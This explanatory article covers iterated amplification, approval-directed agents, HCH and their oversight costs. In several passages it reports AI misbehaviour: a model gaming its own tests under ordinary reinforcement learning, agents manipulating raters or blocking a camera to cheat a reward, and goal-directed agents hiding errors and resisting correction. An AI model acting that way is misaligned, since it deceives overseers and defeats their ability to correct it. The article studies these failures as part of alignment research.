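# Iterated amplification with modelled overseers: how it works and what its consultations and debates cost

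## What is the design for, and who is the overseer?

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training an AI system to do work that no person could demonstrate or grade unaided. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want), developed it from the mid-2010s on, partly at OpenAI. In this design, the system chooses its actions by estimating what a particular person, the overseer, would say about them. The overseer's judgement determines which actions count as good. The system improves its estimates by consulting copies of itself that stand in for the overseer.

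The design is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to let a limited amount of human supervision cover systems that may outperform their supervisors. So far these methods are research proposals, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

### Where human feedback runs out

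A machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can check who won a game of Go, but no program can check whether a car is driving well, so a person demonstrates the task or judges the system's attempts. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these tasks, or take in enough of what the system observed to judge whether it did them properly.

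Someone could judge an economic policy by growth several years later, but a system that gets feedback years late learns very slowly. Developers therefore tend to use a quick proxy, which stops being a good measure once a system optimises it hard enough. Christiano and colleagues give the example of reported user satisfaction, which may track long-term benefit fairly well until a system trained to raise it learns to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

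People already struggle to judge much smaller tasks than these. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions relevant to safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for an AI model working alone. The researchers had picked tasks that are hard for models, so these figures do not describe human judgement in general. On 12.7% of the items, people were right and the model was wrong, so people still had something to add. Raters who saw three candidate answers with reasons from a model were right on 20.6% of the questions that the model got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. The comparison is observational, but it is a reason for caution about any design in which the overseer works with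 AI help.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how strongly a set of experiments supports a conclusion when the experiments share assumptions, so that their errors may be correlated. Training an AI on human approval of such work concentrates its remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper discusses two ways forward. One is to train on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. The other is to improve the training signal, for instance by dividing the task into parts that people can judge. Iterated amplification takes the second approach, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of this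 kind can cope with correlated evidence.

### Arthur and Hugh

In 2014, Christiano described an AI called Arthur with a human overseer called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this kind of agent approval-directed.

A goal-directed agent, by contrast, ranks actions by how far they advance its own goal. A goal-directed chess program plays the move that most improves its chance of winning. Arthur plays the move that Hugh would rate best after study, so Arthur won't play a brilliant move if Hugh could never see the point of it.

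Arthur consults Hugh's judgement of the action rather than trying to bring about a high rating later. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics*, explains why this difference is important, following a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent built to obtain high ratings from a person has a reason to deceive that person, because a fooled rater also gives high ratings. An approval-directed agent judges its plans by how the overseer would rate them now. A plan to brainwash Hugh would leave him delighted, but the present Hugh would rate it very low, so Arthur drops it. Byrnes thinks iterated amplification is a dead end but still considers this idea worth saving.

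How Hugh assigns his ratings also affects what Arthur does. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and assumes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses and accepts a 1% risk of disaster to save a few minutes. To prevent this, the ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Hugh would instead rate the detour 0.999 whether or not the bridge holds, and rate crossing 1 if it holds and 0 if it collapses. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour.

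Christiano gives three main reasons for preferring Arthur to an agent with goals.

- **Specification.** To give an AI the right goal, someone must say what a good outcome is, in principle for the whole future. An overseer who could evaluate that would need to be extraordinarily intelligent. Approval-direction can begin with a simple agent and an ordinary person, and strengthen both together, as long as each overseer approves of the next and can recognise an improvement.
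- **Milder failures.** Imagine that Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly. Arthur then behaves in a lacklustre way, and somebody notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error and to resist correction.
- **No early lock-in.** A goal-directed agent may never repair a bad goal, a bad decision theory or a bad set of starting assumptions, since by its own lights nothing needs repair. Arthur will change its own design, and even its overseer, if Hugh would approve of the change.

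The case has weak points, some of which Christiano raised himself. Arthur has to predict Hugh, and might come to pursue good predictions as a goal. Christiano answers that Arthur's internal steps can be approval-directed too; for example, Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. The regress ends in ordinary program code, just as it does in a goal-directed system. Christiano also worried that thinking for a very long time might change Hugh's priorities in strange ways, so he preferred to define approval by what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk. At first he doubted that searching through possible programs and keeping the best performer would produce such an agent. He later withdrew that conclusion and made this setting a priority. This change matters because developers train today's models with roughly this kind of search.

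Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have since tested the claim about deception experimentally, though in small settings. Their Google DeepMind study, *MONA*, cites Christiano's proposal as a forerunner. They trained agents on the reward for the current step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step would be later, so rewards earned at later steps had no influence on earlier ones. In one task a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. In another task the researchers let the approval depend on how an episode turned out, and the cheating came back, which supports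 Christiano's insistence on judging the action instead of its results. MONA does not help against tricks that fit into a single step, such as a flattering answer, so an agent rewarded with Hugh's actual ratings still gains by misleading him within one action.

### Why Hugh has to be predicted

A real Hugh could not review every one of Arthur's choices. Byrnes points out that a person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, and he estimates that useful work by a very capable AI would take billions or trillions of plan evaluations. Many of those plans would also be expressed in terms a human could not understand. Human time is also expensive, and people answer more slowly than machines.

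In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano proposes that a system consult its overseer very rarely. Whenever the system needs feedback, it tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%, and consults the overseer only on heads. In either case, it predicts what the overseer would say if the coin had come up heads, and acts on that prediction. A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult the overseer on about ten of them.

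Those few consultations provide real answers against which to check the predictor. Since the answers may arrive long after the decision, Hugh can take days over each one. A committee, or in the extreme case an electorate, could take Hugh's place. How often the system must consult Hugh depends on how good the predictor is. A strong predictor can infer from general knowledge of people that Hugh would object to dropping a box marked fragile, while a weak one may need regular examples, although many similar machines can share them.

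A modelled overseer is a prediction of this kind, made by a trained model and used in the overseer's place. In thought experiments, the model gives exactly the answer the person would have given, and the only question is what follows from having an unlimited supply of such answers. In practice, it is a learned predictor that makes mistakes. Christiano and colleagues built one for their 2018 experiments and called it H′. It learned to imitate how an expert divides up a question and combines the partial answers, so the expert didn't have to do this every time. The expert in those experiments was a hand-written algorithm, so H′ never had to model a human being.

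The two senses are easy to confuse. Arthur needs only estimates of Hugh's ratings, and even crude estimates rule out many actions. For example, a fairly weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. A commenter in the forum discussion *Recent AI safety work* instead took an approval-directed agent to be a near-perfect simulation of a person, and asked how Arthur would then differ from an uploaded copy of Hugh.

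Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, every failure of the system is either a failure of prediction or one that would have happened with the real overseer present. A weak predictor will miss things that a person would have caught. Byrnes asks what happens when the learned substitute differs from the real person. Ordinary training raises a similar worry. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive, while machine labels can be brittle or open to exploitation.

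Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a learned overseer in a small pilot. In a grid game from the MONA study, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. With a perfect overseer, the agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. In the best run with a learned overseer, it again never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, mostly because it failed to finish the task. That run had 1,536 training steps, against roughly a million in the original work, and Heath attributes the failures to too little optimisation. The pilot therefore doesn't show how much worse a sufficiently trained agent does with a learned overseer, but it does show that an agent can look safe simply because it gets very little done.

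### Four costs, and why they matter

Overseeing an AI in this way takes time and extra computing, and can make the system less capable. The overseer spends time giving the judgements from which the predictor learns, and more time checking the system afterwards. Training takes extra computing because the developers must run the model of the overseer, and the copies it consults, to produce the answers that the AI learns from. Using the system also takes extra computing if it has to predict or consult before it acts. The system loses capability whenever it passes over a good plan because the overseer, real or modelled, would not have recognised it as good.

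Alignment researchers often call the total the alignment tax, meaning what a developer gives up to have an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *Alignment tax* describes the upper extreme, where aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all.

The size of the alignment tax matters because a large one gives developers an incentive to skimp on alignment, which lets unaligned systems gain influence. Christiano (2017), in *Scalable AI control*, therefore aims for an aligned counterpart to whatever AI techniques actually work, nearly as efficient as the original and still nearly as efficient when the techniques improve. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides this requirement in two. Training competitiveness means that a team with a reasonable lead could use the training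 procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. The overseer's time and the computing used in training affect training competitiveness, while slow or timid behaviour in use affects performance competitiveness. Hubinger's limiting case is the proposal to do nothing, which causes no catastrophe itself but doesn't reduce the danger from everyone else's systems.

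The argument assumes that companies and governments will not accept a large tax for the sake of safety and cannot hold each other to accepting one. If they would or could, a design with a large tax might still be used. Christiano counts willingness to accept the tax as one of two responses to it. The other is technical work to reduce it, which is the aim of his own research. Where that work falls short, he expects a legal and political problem to remain, and its difficulty depends on how closely the aligned system matches its rival.

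## How does an AI consult copies of its overseer?

An approval-directed agent passes over any plan whose merits its overseer can't see, so a more capable agent needs a more capable overseer. Christiano proposes letting the overseer use the agent as an assistant while deciding on ratings. If a weak agent takes long enough over each judgement, it can supervise a slightly more capable one, which can then help to supervise the next. Christiano calls this bootstrapping.

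### Approval-directed bootstrapping

In bootstrapping, the Hugh whose rating Arthur predicts may ask Arthur questions before giving the rating. Answering is itself an action, so Arthur picks the answer that Hugh would rate highest, and the Hugh who rates that answer may consult Arthur too. The same rule applies at every layer, so it defines an infinite series of consultations before Arthur takes a single action.

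Arthur can learn to predict the overseer's ratings instead of carrying out the whole series. Some of the time, the real Hugh rates a proposed action with help from the current Arthur, and Arthur trains on these ratings. An untrained Arthur is little help, so the early ratings are roughly what Hugh would give alone. As Arthur improves, it helps Hugh give better ratings, which Arthur then learns from.

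### HCH and its depth-limited version

Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, defines the ideal form of this process. Hugh has a question-answering machine, and the machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a perfect copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In symbols, let H(Q, M) be the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he has machine M. HCH is a machine M for which

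M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

The definition doesn't specify who plays Hugh or how long each copy may think. It also assumes that the time a copy spends waiting for answers doesn't count toward its limit. Otherwise, all the copies would have to finish within the top copy's time limit.

The equation can have many solutions. If Hugh passes a hard question on unchanged, the equation reduces to M(Q) = M(Q), which any answer satisfies, and no copy ever works on the question. A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, raised a more worrying case, in which the machine gives an answer that brainwashes its reader into repeating it, which also satisfies the equation. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't pick out a single HCH when the chain of questions never ends, and said that someone would have to rule out any bad solution.

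One remedy is for Hugh to answer what he can and pass on only questions that are smaller than the one he received. Another is to limit the depth:

HCH₀(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q with no help

HCHₙ(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can consult HCHₙ₋₁

Each level depends only on the level below it, so there is exactly one solution. The research organisation Ought published a short program of this kind, *Recursive amplification*, with a language model in Hugh's place. At depth 0 the model answers the question directly. At any greater depth it first writes sub-questions, gets them answered at one depth lower, and then uses those answers to answer the original question. In the basic program, a copy doesn't see the larger question its answer is meant to help with. It also writes all its sub-questions at once, so it can't use one answer to choose the next question. Ought leaves fixing these two limitations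 as exercises for the reader.

No one can build a machine that imitates Hugh perfectly, so Christiano also defines versions that use a modelled overseer. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Unlike in a direct prediction of HCH, the predicted Hugh in HCHᴾ gets his help from other predictions, so mistakes in them can affect his answer. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to predict less well but to be easier to implement. It can't be more capable than P, and his intuition was that it would probably be less capable.

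### A bridge plan, two levels down

Suppose Arthur works for a town and is considering whether to approve a plan for a road bridge. Arthur needs a rating for the action "approve the plan as it stands", and Hugh may use two levels of help. Hugh, at level 2, divides the question into three and sends each to a separate copy of himself at level 1. Each of these copies asks two further questions of copies at level 0, which look up or calculate a figure without any help.

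| Question put to a level 1 copy | Answers it gets from level 0 | Answer it sends back |
|---|---|---|
| Can the beams carry twice the heaviest likely load? | The heaviest load is 120 tonnes. The beams fail at 300 tonnes. | Yes, they can carry 2.5 times the load. |
| Will the deck stay dry in a flood as bad as the worst on record? | The river rose 4.1 metres above its normal level. The underside of the deck is 3.8 metres above that level. | No, the water would reach the deck. |
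| Can the town afford the bridge? | The lowest bid is £2.1 million. The budget is £2.4 million. | Yes, with £300,000 to spare. |

Hugh sees only the three answers in the last column. He decides that a flooded deck matters more than a sound budget, and rates approving the plan at 0.1. Arthur also gets a rating for returning the plan with a request to raise the deck by a metre. If Hugh rates that at 0.9, Arthur sends the plan back. The first rating took ten calls: one at the top, three at level 1 and six at level 0.

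None of the lower copies sees the whole plan. The copy that checked the beams doesn't know about the flood, and the copy that checked the budget doesn't know that the deck may have to rise. A higher deck needs longer, more expensive approach ramps and may need heavier supports. Hugh has to notice this at the top and ask about cost and strength again for the revised plan. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses an easier example, the product 351 × 5019. A copy can split this into 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019 and add the results, because the rules of arithmetic guarantee that the sum equals the original product. No similar rule guarantees that the answers about a bridge will combine correctly, so the quality of the final answer depends on how well Hugh divides the question.

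Mistakes can also pass from one level up to the next. If one level 0 copy measures the flood's height from the river bed and another measures the deck's height from the normal water level, the copy above them will compare heights measured from different starting points. Hugh sees only a "yes" or a "no", with nothing to show the error. Ought suggests keeping every sub-question open after its first answer, so that later copies can correct it. Correcting an answer would then mark the answers that depended on it as out of date.

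### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, a copy receives a question and sends back an answer, both in ordinary text, and the exchange ends there. The question has to contain everything the copy needs. If the bridge plan is 400 pages long and each copy has fifteen minutes, Hugh can't send the whole plan and expect a copy to read it. He has to decide which parts to quote, perhaps before he knows which parts matter. A copy that is unsure whether he wants the flood level above the river bed or above sea level can't ask him. Hugh can only send a clearer question to a fresh copy, which has no memory of the first exchange.

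Strong HCH relaxes these limits. A message may contain pointers, which are references to other pieces of text of any length. A copy can open a pointer to read the text, or pass it on unopened. Hugh could send a pointer to the full plan with the question "Is there anything in here about floods?", and the copy could divide the pages among further copies. Strong HCH also lets Hugh send follow-up messages to a copy that has already done some work. In Ought's version, each reply comes with a pointer to the copy's new state, and Hugh can resume from any earlier state as often as he likes.

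*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) gives a looser account of strong HCH, in which the copies can talk to each other directly and can read and write a shared memory. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable picture of his views. Shared memory is convenient, but if any copy can change data that distant copies rely on, it becomes less clear what each copy should do. Ought therefore prefers data that copies can't overwrite, so that each copy has the simple job of returning whatever most helps the copy that called it. Zhu reports that most people use "HCH" for the weak form, while Christiano uses it for the strong one.

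The difference between the two forms affects which problems they can solve, at least in theory. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, assumes that training produces an optimal model and that Hugh can reliably solve any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The copies then act out a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each copy receives the tape, carries out one step and hands the result to the next.

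In weak HCH, the tape has to be short enough to write out in a question. This limits the method to PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), avoids this limit by having the copies ask about the tape instead of passing it along. To work out step 5,000, a copy asks what state the machine was in at step 4,999 and which symbols were under and beside its reading head. The copies who receive those questions ask about step 4,998, and so on back to the start. The questions stay short even when the number of steps is enormous, because very large numbers take only a few digits to write. Weak HCH can therefore solve at least the problems in EXP, which a computer can solve in exponential time. In strong HCH, the copies can use pointers to pass on a tape of any length, so they can solve every problem that some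 program is guaranteed to solve in finite time.

Real people and real models don't meet these assumptions. One commenter on the first proof pointed out that nobody can multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Hubinger notes that Hugh may be unable to check the answers, which are guaranteed correct only if the model is optimal. The proofs also start with a program that solves the problem and show that the copies could run it. For an open-ended task such as designing a safe bridge, the copies would have to work out the method themselves.

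### How many copies does it take?

Suppose every question leads to b sub-questions and there are d levels below the first. The number of calls is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1), when b is greater than 1.

With 10 sub-questions per question and 6 levels below the first, the number of calls, N, is 1,111,111. A million of them, or about 90%, are at the bottom level, and one more level would raise the total to 11,111,111. If each copy works for fifteen minutes, the calls add up to about 278,000 hours, or 139 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. But if every copy sends out all its sub-questions at once and all the copies at a level work in parallel, the answer arrives after seven fifteen-minute periods, or an hour and three quarters.

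A tree this regular would waste effort, because some questions need far more work than others. Ought describes a way to avoid this, in which the copy at the top gets a fixed number of calls and decides how many each sub-question may use. Each copy below divides its own share the same way and returns any calls it doesn't use. In the bridge example, Hugh might allow 900 calls for the strength of the beams and 10 for the budget.

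Reusing answers can save much more. In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver observed that a tree of copies working on a mathematical conjecture might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because copies in different branches don't know what the others have done. A system can avoid this by storing each answer with its question and checking the stored answers before calling another copy. How much this saves depends on where the repetition occurs. In the tree of 1,111,111 calls, reusing an answer at the lowest level saves one call. If two of Hugh's own ten sub-questions are the same, reusing the answer saves 111,111 calls, because it removes that call and everything beneath it. If all the copies at each level ask the same ten questions, the tree shrinks to 61 calls.

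Hubinger's second proof repeats questions in this way. Each question about one step leads to several about the step before, so the number of calls grows by a factor of roughly two or more with each step of the simulated program, but the number of different questions grows only with the square of the number of steps. Without stored answers, even a short program would need an enormous number of copies.

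Perfect copies that see the same text give the same answer, so an answer can be reused without loss. In practice, two copies rarely receive exactly the same text. Almost every question becomes unique if each sub-question comes with an explanation of the larger question behind it, as one of Ought's exercises recommends. Pointers help because a copy that never opened a pointer would have acted the same way whatever the pointer contained, so its answer can be reused when only the unopened contents differ. Ought also suggests training a model to recognise when differently worded questions mean the same thing.

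Mistakes are also more likely in a large tree. If a copy goes wrong once in 10,000 calls, a tree of 1,111,111 calls will contain about 111 mistakes, and the final answer depends on how many of them the copies higher up catch. Zhu describes a remedy called reliability amplification, which combines several answers into a more accurate one. For example, a majority vote among three answers that are each 80% likely to be right would be right 89.6% of the time if their errors were independent. Copies of one person are likely to share blind spots, so the real gain may be smaller. Voting also does little against an argument compelling enough to mislead every copy who reads it. Reducing the number of such inputs is a separate problem, which Christiano calls security amplification.

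### Is the tree as good as one person thinking for a very long time?

Christiano hoped that HCH would capture what he called "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what Hugh would conclude after as much reflection as he liked. The case for this begins with a person who keeps notes. Hugh works on a problem for fifteen minutes, writes down how far he has got, and asks a copy to carry on from there. Ought writes a chain of three such calls on a task x as

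H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

The innermost copy starts from a blank page with two calls still to come, and each later copy gets the previous copy's notes. A tree of copies can pass notes along in the same way through many more sessions. Each copy sends the notes to its first sub-copy, passes the improved notes to the second, and continues through all ten. With six levels below the first, the bottom of the tree has a million consecutive working sessions.

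If a tree can imitate one person thinking for a long time, it can also imitate a team of such people, and then a team of teams. Zhu therefore argues that even weak HCH could reproduce the mental work of an economy as large as the United States'. The FAQ also uses Fermat's last theorem to show how far slow progress might go. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove the theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, made the same progress take 100 times as long. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. A tree in which each copy thinks for fifteen minutes and asks 10 sub-questions reaches that amount of thinking 14 levels below the first.

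The notes are the weak point, because a person who studies for ten years acquires skills and intuitions that are hard to write down, while every copy starts with what Hugh knew at the beginning and has only a short time to read. Zhu's ratios describe people who remember what they have learned, so the ratios don't automatically apply to a series of newcomers. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked what ten levels of copies could achieve if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that they might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of thinking. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would do all day.

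Yudkowsky (2018) presses the same objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He asks how copies who know only arithmetic, and can learn algebra in their single day, could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that rests on calculus and has no obvious everyday analogy. They could operate a Turing machine that runs some other AI, but then that AI would be doing the thinking. The copies' good intentions would not carry over to it, because none of them would understand what it was doing. Yudkowsky calls this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without knowing the language.

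Strong HCH makes learning easier but understanding harder. Zhu considers how copies who don't know calculus could build a rocket, and concludes that this looks difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH. The knowledge would build up in the shared memory as the copies worked on it like ants in a colony, though Zhu is unsure of the details. The individual copies might then not understand what the whole system is doing, which is close to what Yudkowsky fears.

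Christiano conceded to Yudkowsky that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like, and that well-meaning copies could still set a dangerous process running between them. But he thinks that even people who each have only a short time will eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face. The copies also only have to judge a proposed action well enough to tell Arthur whether to take it, which may be easier than inventing the action and doesn't require them to fully match a lifetime of study. For Christiano, the disagreement was about how far mental work can be divided, and he proposed to settle it by experiments on simple tasks where his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differed.

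## How does training replace the tree of copies with one model?

Running a tree of a million copies for every question would take far too much compute. Iterated amplification avoids this by gradually training one model to give the answers the tree would give. The overseer only ever uses a few calls to the current model, and each round of training adds roughly one level to the tree that the model replaces.

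### The amplify-and-distil loop

Each round has two steps. In amplification, the overseer, written H, receives a question, puts sub-questions to copies of the current model and combines their replies into an answer. In distillation, the developers train a new model to produce the same answer directly, in a single call. The new model then replaces the old one as H's assistant, and the next round begins. Stuart Armstrong, in a critique called *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), writes the rule in essentially this form:

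A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Here A[n] is the model after n rounds.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses defending a computer network as an example. A person can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, so the model starts by learning such small judgements. The person then takes on slightly larger tasks and splits them up for the model. Eventually the person can divide the whole job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The method assumes that people can do the smallest tasks and can see how to divide the larger ones.

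Suppose A[0] is useless and H always asks ten sub-questions. In the first round H has to answer alone, so A[1] learns to answer like one unaided person. A[2] learns to answer like a person with ten unaided helpers, and A[3] like a person whose ten helpers each have ten of their own, for a total of 111 people. If every model copied its target perfectly, A[7] would match the tree of 1,111,111 calls described earlier.

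Each training answer takes eleven calls, one for H's own part and ten to the model, rather than about a million, because the model has already learned to answer as the lower levels would. If the developers collect a million training answers in each of seven rounds, they use 77 million calls, about as many as the full tree would need for 70 questions. After that, each new question takes one call. These figures exclude the computing used for training.

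The same saving might help with problems that seem to need an enormous search, such as finding a string of binary digits that passes some test, where each extra digit doubles the number of candidates. In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano's 2018 offer of $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed, one reader asked how the loop could cope with such problems. Another suggested starting with strings short enough to search in full. The distilled model would learn which beginnings are hopeless, so the next amplified system could skip them and search longer strings.

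The first reader objected that such shortcuts may not carry over. A model that has learned to guess the first digit is no help once H has fixed that digit and asked for the rest. The proposed remedy was for H to ask the model how likely each beginning is to lead to a solution, then try the likeliest first. This reduces the average amount of computation but not the worst case. Christiano pointed out that the same difficulty already arises in game-playing programs. They explore a small part of a huge tree, train a model to imitate the result approximately, and use that model to search deeper.

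### The likeness to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, is the best-known example. It learns to estimate which move it will choose and which player will win. Before each move, it uses both estimates to guide a search of 1,600 steps. Training then adjusts the move estimate to match the search's choice, so the next search starts from better estimates. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) treats the search as a form of amplification and the training as distillation. Researchers call the general method expert iteration.

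Iterated amplification has no outside reward, unlike Go, where the rules determine who has won. How H divides questions and combines the replies entirely determines what counts as a good answer. For example, when comparing two plans for a transit system, H has to decide how to weigh lower cost against better service, and the model has to learn that preference along with the engineering.

A commenter on Christiano's post observed that the result of each game keeps AlphaGo Zero's estimates from drifting away from reality, since even a game between two bad players has a winner. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

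Yudkowsky made a related objection in the critique discussed earlier, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies. His example is a neural network that chooses slightly better Go moves if it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, then run it from there. But if the first network stops improving at some point, this procedure won't take the second network any further, and no outside score will reveal the problem. Similarly, the loop can only reach conclusions that H could reach with enough help.

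### The algorithm of 2018

Christiano and colleagues turned the loop into a working program in which a model called X answers questions. A second model, the modelled overseer H′, predicts which sub-questions H would ask and how H would turn the replies into an answer, so that H needn't help produce every training answer.

Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. H asks a sub-question, X replies, and after a fixed number of such exchanges, k, H gives a final answer. The program saves the whole transcript: (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
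2. H′ trains on these transcripts, learning to predict each sub-question and the final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The program saves only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs, learning to go straight from the question to the answer.

For example, one test task can be pictured as a set of 64 numbered lockers. Each contains a slip with a locker number on it, and no two slips have the same number. The question is where someone ends up after following the slips 13 times from a given locker. H asks X where the first six steps lead, asks where six more steps lead from there, and then looks up the last slip. For a single slip, the program gives H the correct number from the data instead of asking X. Facts about the lockers enter the training answers through these look-ups.

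At first X replies at random, so H can only handle two or three steps, using look-ups alone. Once X has learned to answer those questions, H can use it to handle four to seven steps, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Following H's rule all the way down for 63 steps would take 63 look-ups, but with a trained X, H needs two calls and one look-up. X doesn't have to divide the question. It receives all 64 slips at once and may reach the answer by a completely different method. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than solving it whole.

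H′ needs far less data than X because its task is easier. It only has to learn to halve the number of steps, ask two questions and add a look-up if the number is odd, whereas X has to learn to follow any number of steps through any arrangement of slips. Neither H nor H′ ever sees the full set of slips.

The training data for H′ keep changing because every transcript contains replies from X. Early replies are mostly nonsense, and when they are inconsistent H answers with a question mark. Later replies are mostly right, and H builds on them. If H′ were trained only on early transcripts, it would have few examples of H using good replies, so the program has to keep collecting new transcripts from H. X's training answers also change as X improves. To keep the process steady, the program consults a running average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one. The researchers also started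 with problems of size 8 and raised the maximum size, up to 64, whenever X matched at least 85% of its training answers.

### What the experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five tasks, with a hand-written program as H in each.

| Task | How H divides the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a chain of slips for up to 63 steps | Take half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
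| Find the value of a variable defined in terms of others | Find the values of the two variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Add up a function's values over all strings that match a pattern | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links | Find the first point on the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
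| Find the label shared by a connected group of points | Move to a point nearer the labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |

The comparison was ordinary supervised learning, which trained the model directly on the true answers and needed tens of millions of them. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks without seeing the true answers to the full questions, and was at worst modestly slower. It made roughly one call to H for every thousand true answers that supervised learning used. Christiano and colleagues expect H′ to need much more data on realistic tasks, where it might have to be a good language model. But they expect learning to divide a task to remain much less demanding than learning to do the whole task.

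Amplification also used about twice as much computing per question. Each training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′, and X then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much computing as training on them. Producing them in parallel with the training kept the elapsed time the same.

The results show that the loop can be stable without an outside reward, at least when H never makes a mistake and an exact rule exists for dividing each question. They don't show that people can divide realistic tasks, or that a model could learn people's messy ways of dividing them. The researchers also chose practice questions that covered every sub-question H might ask. For a real task, the developers would have to work out that range. For example, a model that had practised judging bridge plans but not estimating flood levels would be a poor assistant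 when H needed a flood estimate to judge a bridge plan.

X was a small model that started with no knowledge. A developer today could start with a large language model, so A[0] would be useful from the first round, but it would also have any faults from its earlier training.

### Does good behaviour survive distillation?

The argument for safety is inductive. It assumes that H can be trusted, that H remains trustworthy when working with trustworthy assistants, and that distillation preserves whatever made the amplified system trustworthy. If these assumptions hold in every round, the final model can be trusted too.

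Copying is never perfect, however. In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the amplified system it learned from. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on harder questions than X was on the easier questions used to answer them, because it needed several correct replies from X at once. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives an example of how these errors can build up. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, and a single failure among ten combined decisions spoils the result, the combined result is wrong 9.6% of the time. If the next model copies that failure rate and H again combines ten decisions, the rate rises to 63%.

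This calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that H never catches one. In the experiment on network distances, H had ways to catch them. When X proposed a first step, H obtained a second candidate, looked up whether each was next to the starting point, and threw out any that wasn't. Errors need not grow if H can remove them faster than each round adds new ones. But there is no such simple check for whether a report has left out an important risk.

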